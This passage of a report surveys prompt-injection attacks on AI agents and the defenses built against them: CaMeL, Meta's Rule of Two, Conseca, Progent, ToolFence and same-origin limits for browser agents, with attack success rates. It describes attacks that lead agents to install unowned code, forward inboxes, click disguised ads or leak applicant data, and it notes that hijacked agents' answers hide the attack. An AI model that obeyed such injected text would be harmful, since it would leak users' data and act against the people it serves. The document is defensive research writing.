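Some dangerous text does not look like an injection. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found that guidance files on 120 domains referred to resources nobody had claimed. A criminal could have claimed one and used it to supply malware. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that many agents installed such content automatically. The files appear to have been ordinary documentation, so an agent following them would have had no reason to suspect their source, and a search for phrases about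 ignoring instructions would have found nothing.

Agents may also follow a site's instructions because their users tell them to. Andrews tested three Claude models with harmless headers that contained directions. The models did not act on these directions by default, but they did in seven of nine runs when the user's request said to follow the site's directions.

Victims might not notice either, since the late 2025 contest showed that a hijacked agent's final answer often gives no sign of the attack. A company might never find out that its agent had sent one file to a stranger, especially if it kept no record of what the agent read.

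Still, a large campaign is less likely to go undetected than a small, targeted theft. A campaign that took money from thousands of users would produce complaints and unexplained payments, even if every agent concealed what it had done. It would also need to place injections on pages that many agents visit, where researchers would be more likely to find them. The lack of confirmed losses is therefore reasonable evidence that mass theft through public web pages was rare up to late 2026, but only weak evidence about attacks on individual companies. Developers of commercial agents could check their own records for such attacks, but none of these studies includes data on what customers' agents did after reading an injection.

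## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A company may never find out which injections its agents have read, but it can decide in advance what those agents are able to do. Training makes an agent harder to fool, while other designs assume that somebody will eventually fool it and use ordinary software to restrict the actions it can then take.

### The case for planning around failure

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Detectors, special markers and training can make successful attacks rarer, but David C does not expect these measures to end them.

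David C therefore recommends putting more effort into safeguards that constrain the system's actions and are not language models. A simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools the company would give that stranger. Developers should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

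SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL and few were protected. David C fears that companies will repeat this with AI agents.

Injections now rarely succeed against the best models in most published tests, which is compatible with David C's argument. But those rates depend on the attacker, as Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 showed when they used a stronger attacker. A limit that ordinary software enforces works no matter how persuasive the injection is, just as a check on a visitor's phone works no matter how well a bot reads distorted letters.

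### CaMeL step by step

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that there had been "alarmingly little progress" on a robust solution before CaMeL.

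Suppose the home baker asks a CaMeL agent to email the ingredients on a sourdough page to a sister, Ana.

1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but nothing from the web. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the ingredients, looks up Ana's address and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the page's text without ever showing it to the planning model.
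3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns a list of ingredients.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these labels, called capabilities, are what CaMeL's security rules act on. They also carry over to anything the program computes from the data.
5. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels against the developer's rules. One rule might say that private data can go only to people who already have permission to read it.

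Now suppose someone leaves a comment on the page telling AI systems to forward the baker's inbox to a stranger. The comment may fool the second model, but that model can only return text, which the software treats as a list of ingredients. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so at worst Ana gets a strange email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as "control-flow integrity", which means the agent's tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. The page can influence which branch of the program runs, for example if the program tries a second recipe when the first lists no ingredients, but it cannot add a branch. The rules in step 5 provide a separate protection, which depends on how well the developer writes them.

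CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true. If the comment asks for praise of a brand of flour, the second model could add the brand to the list, and Ana would receive the advertisement. A false claim in a summary or a wrong phone number could reach a user the same way. If the program pays an account whose number it takes from a web page, an attacker who changes the number may get the money unless a rule prevents it.

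### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack and travel. Its automated attacker could observe only whether an injection worked and had six rounds to improve each one.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 26% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
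| GPT-5.4 mini | 77% | 53% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 39% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL protected agents very well, but they completed far fewer tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it prevented about one successful attack per hundred attempts and kept the agent from finishing 30 of every hundred tasks. That is a poor trade if real attackers are no better than the one tested. CaMeL is more useful against attackers who have much longer to search, because its main guarantee does not depend on how many injections they try.

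All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel tasks. Some of AgentDojo's travel attacks only try to make the agent choose a different, legitimate hotel. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another defense, excludes two such attacks from its tests because someone who controls a hotel's listing could simply change the information in it. If these attacks account for CaMeL's failures, which seems likely, the failures come from false data, which CaMeL's main guarantee does not cover.

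Ma and colleagues have also developed a competing defense, and all five models they tested are fairly small or old. More capable models should lose fewer completed tasks, because the planning model has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models, the drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

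CaMeL can also be slow. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found that CaMeL took 12.95 times as long to run as an unprotected agent, while their own system took 1.63 times as long.

Some requests don't fit the design. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list" and the list is on a web page, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the page. Ordinary agents are also most vulnerable on these requests. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o mini in 88 percent of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 43 percent where the request specified everything.

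### Screens and teams of agents

An agent that operates a graphical interface normally looks at the screen before every click, but CaMeL doesn't allow its planning model to do this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write a program that covers whatever might appear on the screen. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

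The many branches give an attacker more steps to exploit. A web-browsing program usually includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site. The click was part of the plan, so control-flow integrity did not prevent it. Rules about data are also hard to apply, because the same click command can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried checking each click against the page's code or with a second model, but found attacks that could get past these checks.

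Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap in a system of three CaMeL agents that give each other work. A coordinator got job applicants' details from a database agent, then told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

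The fix is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the fix. Few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

### The Rule of Two and user approval

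Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to limit the damage. It lists three properties that an agent can have:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that until injections can be reliably detected and refused, an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies does all three, so an injection in a spam message could make it send private mail to the attacker. The developer can block this attack by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by requiring approval for messages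 to new recipients.

A developer can apply the rule without building a new kind of agent, and can check whether an agent follows it by looking at the agent's list of tools. But Meta notes that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or give its user false information. Many of the most useful agents also need all three properties, and for those the rule mostly relies on a person to approve the agent's actions.

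People are not very good at reviewing permission requests. Li and colleagues write that users accept the vast majority of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, point to earlier research in which users failed to notice warnings or act on them, and frequent requests made people less careful. Meta itself gives the example of a user "blindly confirming" a warning. Approval is also a weak check when the attack closely resembles the task. If the user has asked the agent to pay a $100 bill and an injection changes only the account number, the request will show the expected action and amount.

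Approval works better when requests are rare and show exactly what will happen. Some researchers want to automate part of the decision. The University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a May 2026 study that examined what influences people's permission decisions and trained a model to predict them. Such a model would reduce interruptions, but a prediction of what the user would normally allow could be wrong in the unusual cases where approval matters most.

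### Policies that a model writes for each task

A fixed set of permissions is usually too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. An agent needs to send email when the user asks it to reply to someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. In Conseca and Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task, and ordinary software enforces the policy.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system designed at Google in which a model writes rules for what the agent may do on each request. The model receives the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rules might let it send messages only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it from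 deleting anything. The model also writes a reason for each rule so that people can check it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, using an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Some tasks failed because Conseca's policy blocked harmless steps, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. The agent completed an average of 12.2 tasks with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned all changes.

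The security test was a single planted email with a request to forward messages about security problems to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort the inbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. In that case, the policy could not distinguish the planted request from a real one.

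*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections to Conseca, which apply even if the enforcement software works perfectly. The design assumes that the policy model is safe, and a hijacked agent could reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each look harmless.

Conseca writes its policy once, before the agent has read anything, but Progent, which Shi and colleagues developed, can revise its policy as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The initial policy lets the agent search only for that email. If the email asks for a summary on Slack, a model proposes adding permission to post there. A solver, a program that compares sets of logical rules exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow anything the old one did not. A change that only removes permissions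 takes effect immediately, but somebody has to approve a change that adds any.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on ordinary tasks. Only 6 percent of policy changes added permissions, so a user would have few to approve. In the main tests, the researchers approved all of these automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent therefore depends partly on how often an injection manipulated the model that proposed the changes. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

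On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

Ma and colleagues report less favorable results for Progent. On AgentDojo, their attacker succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Progent with GPT-4o mini, and Progent lowered the share of tasks completed by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The drop was much larger on AgentDyn, where tasks are more open-ended and the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from other people. GPT-4o mini completed 47 percent of AgentDyn tasks without Progent and only 7 percent with it, and 13 percent of attacks still succeeded.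 A policy model can easily infer what "change my address" requires, but a request to deal with whatever a colleague has sent gives it much less information.

ToolFence tries to keep more of these tasks possible by having a separate model review any permission that the first policy left out. It also checks where important details came from, so a payment must go to the account in the bill that the user named. Li and colleagues report that, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero and lowered the share of tasks completed by two percentage points. They built the system and ran the tests themselves, and the paper dates from November 2026, so others have had little time to attack it.

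### Browsers and the separation between websites

Web browsers have had a strict limit of this kind since 1995. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one website cannot read or change a page from another, even if both are open at once or one contains the other in a frame. A person can therefore visit a malicious site while logged in to a bank without the site reading the bank's pages. But an agent that can read and click on everything in the browser can carry information across this boundary.

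Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. Four of them let the agent access frames from other websites and type into pages: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet. If an injection succeeds in one of these browsers, a malicious advertisement could get the agent to copy private text from the surrounding page and submit it to the attacker. The browser's protection then depends on how well the model resists injection.

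The researchers demonstrated such a theft only on Atlas. The other three resisted their simple injections, and the researchers did not try to develop better ones. OpenAI declined the report, saying it did not include a full prompt injection attack. The finding about access is more important than the single demonstration because it would still matter if Atlas could resist that injection. Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that appeared on the screen as dots and run its own code inside other sites' pages.

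Firefox's AI mode was the least risky and the least capable. It gave the model the text of the main page when the user clicked a button, and could not act on websites. Brave's Leo and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge also could not type into pages, though Copilot could read several open tabs without asking. Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts. Kohlbrenner says in the University of Washington's account of the work that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

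In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft on browsers it did not name and also recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing browser agents often moved data between sites even when nobody was attacking them. They built a mechanism that enforces the policy on the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and report that it slowed the browser only slightly and preserved the agent's usefulness. But some tasks that people want, such as copying a flight time from an email into a calendar, require the agent to move data between sites, so the browser needs some way to recognize them.

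### Use in products

The products that companies have described publicly use parts of these designs. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Chrome's Agent Origin Sets feature is meant to restrict the agent to websites related to its task, but it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related or whether an injection could influence the decision. Claude for Chrome blocks the agent from certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Google Workspace can remove suspicious links or ask the user before acting. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to recognize dangerous actions, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's.

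OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take. It advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. This is close to David C's advice, though companies may not follow OpenAI's recommendations.

Full separation of planning from reading seems to be much less common, and no major developer appears to have announced a general-purpose agent that works this way. One likely reason is that agents built this way complete fewer tasks. Another is that developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, whereas they can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues have written versions of Progent for LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents. In their tests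 on these toolkits, attack success fell to around 1 percent, but they do not report any company using Progent with real customers.
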